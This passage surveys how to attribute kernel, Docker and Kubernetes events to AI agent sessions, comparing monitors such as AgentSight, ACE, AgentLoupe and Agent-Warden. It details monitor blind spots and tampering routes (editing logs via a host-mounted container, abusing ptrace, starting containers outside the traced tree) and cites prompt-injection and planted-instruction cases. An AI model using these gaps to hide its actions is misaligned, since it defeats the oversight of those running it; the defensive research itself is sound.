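The Kubernetes audit log is separate from Linux audit. The API server writes it, and each record includes the account, the time, the action and the object. For a pod that agent-sandbox creates from scratch, three records form the chain:

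| Request | Account | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Create `Sandbox` object `tests-1` | The agent's | From the agent to the `Sandbox` |
| Create the pod | The controller's | From the `Sandbox` to the pod |
| Assign the pod to a node | The scheduler's | From the pod's unique ID to the node |

The pod's unique ID is also in its cgroup path on the new node, which leads to process 9144.

If the agent runs in a pod and uses that pod's own credentials, the first record also includes the pod's name. The record never includes a PID. If an agent on a laptop uses a developer's credentials instead, the record shows the developer's account whether the developer or the agent made the request.

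Administrators have to turn the log on and choose its level of detail. The `Metadata` level omits the contents of requests, including labels and the field that ties a pod to its `Sandbox`. The `Request` level includes both. For `kubectl exec`, the log records the command the caller requested. If that command is a shell, the log omits whatever the agent later types into it.

### What the agent could alter

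In this section, "the agent" means the commands the model chooses to run, because the software around the model may have permissions those commands lack.

| Record | Writer | Could the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Docker's events and logs | Docker | Yes, with unrestricted access to Docker's socket |
| Proxy log | The operator's proxy | Not if the proxy blocks requests that expose the host |
| Label in the agent's own request | The agent | Yes |
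| Label added on the way | Proxy or API server | Not on a Docker container; on a pod, only with permission to update it |
| Kubernetes audit log | API server | Not without control of the API server's machine or log storage |
| Provider's request log | Provider | No, but it may identify only an account |

The first row follows from how much Docker's service can do. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket effectively gives access to the host. An agent could request a container with the host's entire file system mounted, then edit the logs from inside it. Sending log entries to another machine as they are written would preserve those from before the attack.

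Claude Code's own session files have a similar weakness. Claude Code stores them in `~/.claude`, and its sandbox blocks writes to most of that directory. But Docker commands have to run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, so they can change the session files, even though they are the commands for which a trustworthy record matters most.

If twenty agents share one access key, the provider's log records the same account for all of them. Each request then needs a session ID to tell them apart, for example in the text that AWS delivers to a new microVM. That ID is reliable only if the model can't choose it.

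### Several agents on one desktop

Computer-use agents need a graphical desktop. Claude Code's computer-use feature operates the user's real desktop, with no isolated environment. Other setups put a desktop in a container or pod, and Kubernetes' announcement of agent-sandbox v0.1.1 includes an example for Google's Gemini models.

If several applications or agents share that desktop, they also share a container ID, and usually a cgroup and a PID namespace. A session label on the container applies to all of them, so telling them apart requires tracing process lineage inside the container. On a desktop, that lineage often leads to the wrong program.

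Suppose agents A and B share a desktop. Agent A clicks the browser icon, and later agent B runs a command to open a web page:

| PID inside | Program | Parent | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Desktop panel | 1 | Desktop start-up |
| 30 | Agent A's control program | 1 | Desktop start-up |
| 31 | Agent B's control program | 1 | Desktop start-up |
| 58 | `xdotool`, which simulates mouse clicks | 30 | A clicks the icon |
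| 60 | Firefox | 24 | The panel receives the click |
| 71 | Second Firefox command | 31 | B opens a page |
| 72 | Firefox process for B's page | 60 | The running browser receives B's request |

Agent A's click reaches the panel as a message through the display server, so Firefox descends from the panel rather than from A. Agent B's command finds the browser already running, gives it the address and exits. The process that loads B's page is therefore a child of the browser that A opened, and tracing its forks would lead to that browser but not to B.

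The control programs can log each click and command with its time, and an investigator could match those times to new processes. This matching becomes guesswork when both agents act at nearly the same moment or when an application takes several seconds to respond.

Each agent could have its own display, panel and browser profile, all started by its own control program. A click by agent A would then reach A's panel, and the new browser would descend from A's control program. If the agents shared a panel, giving each its own cgroup inside the container would not help much, since process 60 would inherit the panel's cgroup. Separate containers would also keep each agent's processes under its own control program, and the container ID would again distinguish the agents. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends separate environments for users or workloads that must not share data, which would also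 separate their process records.

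## Attributing operating-system events to agents across containers, 2025–2026

A session label can tie a container to the agent session that requested it, but it doesn't show which of the model's responses led to a particular process or file change. The model's responses reach the agent over an encrypted connection, while the kernel records only what the agent's processes do afterward. In 2025 and 2026 researchers built several monitors to connect the responses to those kernel events.

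### AgentSight: descent, time and matching arguments

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that needs no changes to the agent. Some of its eBPF probes attach to `SSL_read` and `SSL_write`, functions that many programs call to receive and send encrypted data. These probes copy each message after decryption or before encryption, which gives AgentSight the text of prompts and responses. Other probes record program starts, opened files and network connections. To limit volume, AgentSight filters events in the kernel, keeping only those from the agent's process and its descendants.

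A program outside the kernel then links responses to events, using three signals:

- Descent: the event comes from a process that the agent started, directly or through other processes.
- Time: the event follows the response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Arguments: a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

Suppose agent 41000 receives a response containing the command `pytest tests/login.py` and 80 milliseconds later forks a shell to run it. All three signals (descent, timing and arguments) agree. If the response contains only the command `build.sh`, and the script starts forty compilers over the next minute, descent still links the compilers to the agent, but most of them start after the time window has closed, and their arguments don't appear in the response.

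Attribution is harder with subagents. If two subagents in process 41000 receive the same test command within half a second, the tests' descent, timing and arguments don't show which response started which test.

If the host's Docker service starts a container, AgentSight's kernel filter would discard the container's events before this matching, because the container's processes do not descend from the agent. The record would still include the Docker client and its command line, because the agent started that process.

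Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. With AgentSight, reading a repository took 3.4% longer, writing code 4.9% and compiling 0.4%, an average of 2.9%. The largest difference is about one second in 23, and a model's response time can easily vary by that much.

Zheng and colleagues also present three case studies of AgentSight. In the first, a web page with hidden instructions led a coding agent to send the machine's password file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, from which a second language model identified an attack. In the second, an agent kept repeating a failing web search. In the third, six agents worked on one repository, and AgentSight's 3,153 merged events showed that they delayed each other over locked files. These cases show that the combined record can be useful, but Zheng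 and colleagues did not measure how often AgentSight links an event to the wrong response.

### Finding an agent inside a container

AgentSight's probes have to be on the program file that does the encryption, and in a container that file may be hard to locate. The source code of eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 0.2.9* (2026), from the open-source group that develops the tool, handles a named Docker container in four steps:

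1. AgentSight asks Docker for the host PID of the container's first process.
2. It checks whether that process's program contains its own encryption code, as Node.js does, or has loaded the OpenSSL library.
3. If not, it checks the process's children, then their children, and so on.
4. It places the probes on the first suitable file, which it reaches through the host's `/proc`.

The third step is necessary because a container's first process is often a small wrapper that only starts the real application.

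The search would miss an agent started with `docker exec`, because such a process does not descend from the container's first process. Foolish Manifesto's *Linux Containers and Docker pstree* shows `pstree` leaving out a shell started this way, because it draws the process tree from PID 1 down.

Two containers that use the same image can also share a program file. The kernel attaches this kind of probe to a file rather than a process, so a probe meant for one container may also run in the other. AgentSight would then need each event's host PID to separate the two containers' model traffic.

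According to its documentation, eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29* supports Docker containers, but eBPF cannot capture the model traffic of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor runs mostly on macOS and Windows and sends messages in a format that AgentSight does not decode. AgentSight reads Cursor's session files instead, so its record of this agent depends on the application that AgentSight is supposed to check.

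### ACE: one tracer for each container

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave every agent session its own container and tracer, which avoided most of the work of matching events to agents. They were building ACE, a collection of 4,047 recorded sessions, to test whether system calls help detect attacks on agents. Each session includes the agent's transcript, a list of the tools it could use and a log of system calls.

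A monitor might need both application records and system calls, because which of them works better depends on the attack. King and colleagues scored ten detectors by how reliably they ranked malicious sessions above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a tool secretly copied credentials into a log file, detectors that used only application records (the transcript, prompt and tool list) averaged 0.586, while those that used only system calls averaged 0.976. When an attack planted misleading references in documents the agent retrieved, the averages were 0.906 for application records and 0.703 for system calls. Combining the two is useful only if both records belong to the same session.

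To ensure this, a launcher in each container runs the agent under `strace -f`, which traces the agent's process and every child it creates. King and colleagues rely on the fact that a process can create children only in its own PID namespace or one below it, so the traced tree cannot extend to the host or to a neighboring container. They also rely on each `strace` writing to its own file, so events from different sessions do not mix.

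They checked this with ten trials, each running three sessions at once. Each session ran a script whose commands, file names and written data included a tag unique to that session, such as `ACEATTR-t04s2`. The 30 logs contained 8,240 events from 450 PIDs, as numbered inside the containers. A tag appeared in 720 logged lines, and it always matched the session that owned the log.

Only about 9% of the events had a tag, so this search alone could not rule out a stray untagged event. A monitor on the host covered the rest by reading each process's cgroup 20 times a second. Its readings showed that every PID in the logs was in the right container.

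The test scripts produced about 275 events per session, far fewer than the average of about 3,500 in real agent sessions in ACE. No errors occurred in 30 sessions, but the true share of sessions with an error could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. The argument from PID namespaces is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the number of trials.

### What the method assumes

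The argument requires that a container hold only one session and that the tracer start before the agent. King and colleagues list three kinds of deployment that do not meet these conditions:

- Agents that run directly on a shared host, with no wrapper around the session. Nothing marks where the session's process tree begins.
- Agents that were already running in the background when the tracer started. A scan of `/proc` could recover the current process tree, but King and colleagues did not test this, and the scan would show an orphan's new parent instead of its original one.
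- Agents built into code editors or desktop applications. The user and the agent both start processes through the same application, so descent does not separate them.

For these cases they suggest eBPF probes that tag each program with its cgroup or PID namespace when it starts, tracers that attach late, or extensions to the editor. Each would have its own errors.

The method also assumes that the agent does not interfere with the tracer. The container has the `SYS_PTRACE` privilege so that `strace` can work, and the agent could use the same privilege to do so. The log would probably include the attempt, because `ptrace` is one of the 15 system calls it covers, but none of ACE's detectors use that information. The log file is also in the agent's own container, as ALASTOR's was.

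Even under these conditions, the method identifies only the session. King and colleagues say that determining which of the agent's tool calls caused an event is harder and remains an open problem.

### A container outside the traced tree

Suppose an agent in such a container can reach the host's Docker socket and asks for a second container to run a project's tests. `strace` follows the Docker client and logs the request it writes to the socket. But the host's Docker service starts the second container, and that service does not descend from the agent, so `strace` never attaches to the tests. The tests also have no PIDs in the agent's container, so a search of its `/proc` would not find them either.

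The log would then contain the request but none of its effects. It might also lack the new container's ID, which would help link the two. Docker's reply includes the ID after the headers, but ACE's `strace` keeps only the first 256 bytes of each piece of data. King and colleagues ran their containers without mounting any of the host's directories, so their agents had no Docker socket and this situation could not arise.

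A command that enters the agent's own container through `docker exec` would also be missing, because its parent is outside the traced tree. Because of the same arrangement, killing the `docker exec` client doesn't stop the shell it started, according to a comment in the source code of execkit, a library that gives agents shell sessions. Execkit therefore has to enter the container and kill the shell separately.

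### Precision and completeness

The ACE test measured precision, the share of events in a session's log that belong there. It did not measure completeness, the share of the session's events that reached the log:

precision = correctly assigned events / all events assigned to the session

completeness = correctly assigned events / all events the session caused

Suppose a session starts 40 processes in its own container and 60 in another container started by the host's Docker service. `strace` records only the first 40, so its precision is 100% but its completeness is 40%.

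King and colleagues confirmed that each log included its own session's tag, but they did not compare the number of tagged lines with the number each script should have produced, which would have measured completeness for events inside the container. Houssel and colleagues used known totals in this way to measure log loss in provenance recorders. `strace` is less likely to lose events to a full buffer because it pauses the process at each recorded call.

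ACE can miss a link in the lineage because its list of system calls includes `clone` and `clone3`, which create most processes, but not `vfork`. `strace -f` still follows a child created with `vfork`, so the child's events appear in the right session's log. But the log does not record the call that created the child, so it does not show the child's parent.

Completeness also depends on which events count as caused by the session. If an agent schedules a script and the system runs it an hour later, an investigator would probably want the script's actions in the agent's record. A tracer that follows only the agent's descendants would miss them.

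### AgentLoupe: a label that passes through files and sockets

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, designed a monitor for such delayed effects. Like AgentSight, AgentLoupe uses eBPF to copy model traffic outside its encryption. When it detects a new prompt, it gives the thread that sent the prompt a numbered label. Later system calls pass the label on:

| Event | Label passes from | Label passes to |
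|---|---|---|
| A process forks | Parent | Child |
| A process writes a file | Process | File |
| A process opens a file | File | Process |
| A process runs a file as a program | File | Process |
| A process connects or sends through a socket | Process | Socket |
| A process receives through a socket | Socket | Process |

AgentLoupe keeps the labels in eBPF maps, which are tables in the kernel's memory, and looks them up by process, file or socket. It does not require a modified kernel.

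Suppose prompt 17 leads agent 41000 to write `report.sh` and schedule it to run every hour. Both the script and the schedule file receive label 17, and the agent then exits. An hour later the system's scheduler, `cron`, opens the schedule and starts a shell that runs the script. The shell does not descend from the agent, but it gets label 17 from the files. Any connections it makes also get the label.

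Without limits, labels could spread to much of the machine. AgentLoupe therefore starts a new label with each independent prompt, does not let an older label replace a newer one, and blocks labels from other sessions. When it blocks a transfer, it records a link between the two labels, so an investigator can follow the influence without merging the two tasks.

These rules could still mislabel a subagent's command. If two subagents share a thread, the second one's prompt replaces the first one's label, so a command that the first subagent starts afterward would inherit the second one's label.

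Bao and colleagues measured the overhead on three tasks with Claude Code, averaging five runs of each. They ran AgentSight on the same machine, and also AgentLoupe with label passing turned off:

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe, no label passing | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a repository | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

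The negative figure suggests some random variation, but passing labels clearly adds overhead to the compiling task, which makes many system calls and few requests to the model.

In the first of two case studies, an agent installed a scheduled job that later opened a connection for an attacker. AgentLoupe's 165 log entries linked that connection to the original request through the script. The log covered five exchanges with the model but contained only one session chain, so a label may not identify which response led to an event.

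In the second case study, one session wrote a harmful instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. A later session read the file and ran the command in it. AgentLoupe's 126 entries linked the two sessions through the file, although neither had started the other.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Records of process descent do not capture this kind of influence between agents.

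Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss the links in both of their cases, but they leave a direct comparison to future work. They acknowledge that they have not measured AgentLoupe's error rates. The tool could label unrelated events or fail to pass a label on, and two successful cases do not show how often either happens.

### Shared volumes, copied images and guest kernels

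Bao and colleagues do not describe any tests with containers, but their rules suggest where the labels would survive.

A shared volume is the most favorable case. If an agent edits a source file and a test container on the same machine mounts that directory, both use the same file object in the same kernel. AgentLoupe looks up that object rather than the path, so a test process that opens the file should receive the agent's label even if the path differs. This could link the tests to the agent without a record of the request to Docker, but any other container that opened the file could get the label too. If the volume were on a network and the test container ran on another machine, that machine's kernel would not have the label.

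Attribution is less certain when Docker builds an image, because Docker copies the agent's files into new ones that start without labels. A copy receives a label only if the process that writes it has one. Docker's service might get a label when it receives the agent's files through a socket, if it uses system calls that AgentLoupe covers. The label is lost when another machine downloads the image, because it isn't stored in the file's contents.

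If Docker's service does receive labels, AgentLoupe could attribute one agent's processes to another, because everyone on the machine shares that service. Suppose agent A's request gives the service label 17, and agent B, in another session, then requests a container. AgentLoupe's rule against labels from other sessions would block B's label, and B's container could inherit 17 from the service. The blocked transfer would leave a link to B's label in the log, but B's processes would appear under A's label.

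In the earlier example, session A caused 100 process starts, 60 of them in a Docker container. If labels passed through Docker's service and also reached 20 processes in B's container, the two methods would compare as follows:

| Method | Assigned to A | Correct | Precision | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descent from the agent | 40 | 40 | 100% | 40% |
| Labels through Docker's service | 120 | 100 | 83% | 100% |

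(The numbers are invented.) A test that reported only precision would favor the first method, even though it missed the whole test container.

Labels would not carry over into a guest with its own kernel, because the host's eBPF maps have no entries for processes or files that exist only in the guest. If a microVM used a labeled disk image, the host could label the process that runs the microVM, but not any individual process inside it. A second copy of AgentLoupe could run in the guest, but it would number its labels separately, so its label 17 would be unrelated to the host's.

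### Agent-Warden: marking processes and files

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, take a narrower approach. Agent-Warden does not read model traffic and therefore cannot connect an event to a prompt. It marks processes and files as associated with a monitored agent, using four rules:

- A child inherits its parent's mark.
- A marked process marks any regular file it successfully writes to.
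- A marked file marks any process that successfully reads from it.
- When a marked child exits, its parent receives the mark.

Cui and colleagues express the rules as a calculation. A row of ones and zeros, τ, shows which processes and files have a mark. Each event has a matrix *C*, with a 1 where the event could carry a mark from one item to another. The next state is

τ<sup>(t+1)</sup> = τ<sup>(t)</sup> ∨ (τ<sup>(t)</sup> ⊗ *C*<sup>(t)</sup>)

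Here ⊗ is matrix multiplication with ones and zeros, and ∨ means "or", so an item that has a mark keeps it. For an agent's script, a file and an unrelated program that reads the file, the calculation gives:

| Event | Script | File | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Script writes the file | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reader reads the file | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agent-Warden updates only the two items involved in each event. It can store the marks in a table keyed by PID, which works on older kernels but needs careful cleanup, because a new process could otherwise inherit the mark of an old one with the same PID. Alternatively, it can attach each mark to the kernel's own object for the process or file, as ProvBPF does.

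The main test of Agent-Warden followed a file between two unrelated process trees. An agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it with `mv`. A separate monitoring script then started `cat`, which read the renamed file. Agent-Warden linked the read to the agent because its mark was attached to the file, not to the file's name. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent application reports about itself, did not record the later steps.

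Cui and colleagues ran this test 30 times with each storage method on each of two machines, and all 120 runs produced the expected graph. They had written the sequence in advance and knew which links to expect, so the result confirms that the rules work as designed but doesn't give an error rate for the unpredictable activity of a real agent.

In a separate test with 1,000 rounds of process and file operations, Agent-Warden increased running time by 0.2% or 1.1% on an x86 machine, depending on the storage method, and by 3.5% on an ARM machine with either method. The x86 increases are smaller than their standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.4 percentage points, so they could be mostly noise.

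The fourth rule is the most likely to create false links. It preserves the connection to a short-lived helper process, but marks the parent even if the parent never used the child's output. In the test, when `cat` exited, it passed its mark to the monitoring script. Everything the script later wrote would receive the mark, including reports about other programs. Cui and colleagues add that an orphaned process may pass its mark to the process that adopts it, such as systemd, the first process on many Linux systems. Under the first rule, every service that systemd started afterward would inherit the mark.

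Agent-Warden can also lose marks. They disappear when the machine restarts, and a file loses its mark if the kernel drops the file's object from memory, which it may do when memory is short. Agent-Warden does not follow sockets or pipes, so a request to Docker would not pass a mark to the new container. But a process in that container would receive the mark if it read a marked file on a shared volume while the file's object was still in memory.

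### Nested containers

None of the four papers describes a test with nested containers. King and colleagues used one level of Docker containers, and Cui and colleagues ran their tests directly on physical machines. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Bao and colleagues report container tests, although AgentSight's software now supports Docker.

On the build server from the first section, the result would depend on where the trace begins. Suppose the outer container's first process starts both the agent and the nested Docker engine, and the agent then uses the engine to start the inner container. The inner container's first process, 48210, would descend from the engine, not the agent. A trace that starts at the agent, as in ACE and AgentSight, would miss it. A trace that starts at the outer container's first process would include it, and would assign it to the right session if the outer container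 held only one session.

An `strace` log from the outer container would have the same PID mismatch that split processes in SPADE's graphs. Process 48210 would appear in the log as 57, but if it forked a child, the recorded return value would be the child's PID in the inner container, perhaps 2.

A test could extend King and colleagues' method by running tagged scripts in both the outer and the inner container, with a known number of processes in each. Errors of precision would appear as tags in the wrong log, and errors of completeness as missing tags.
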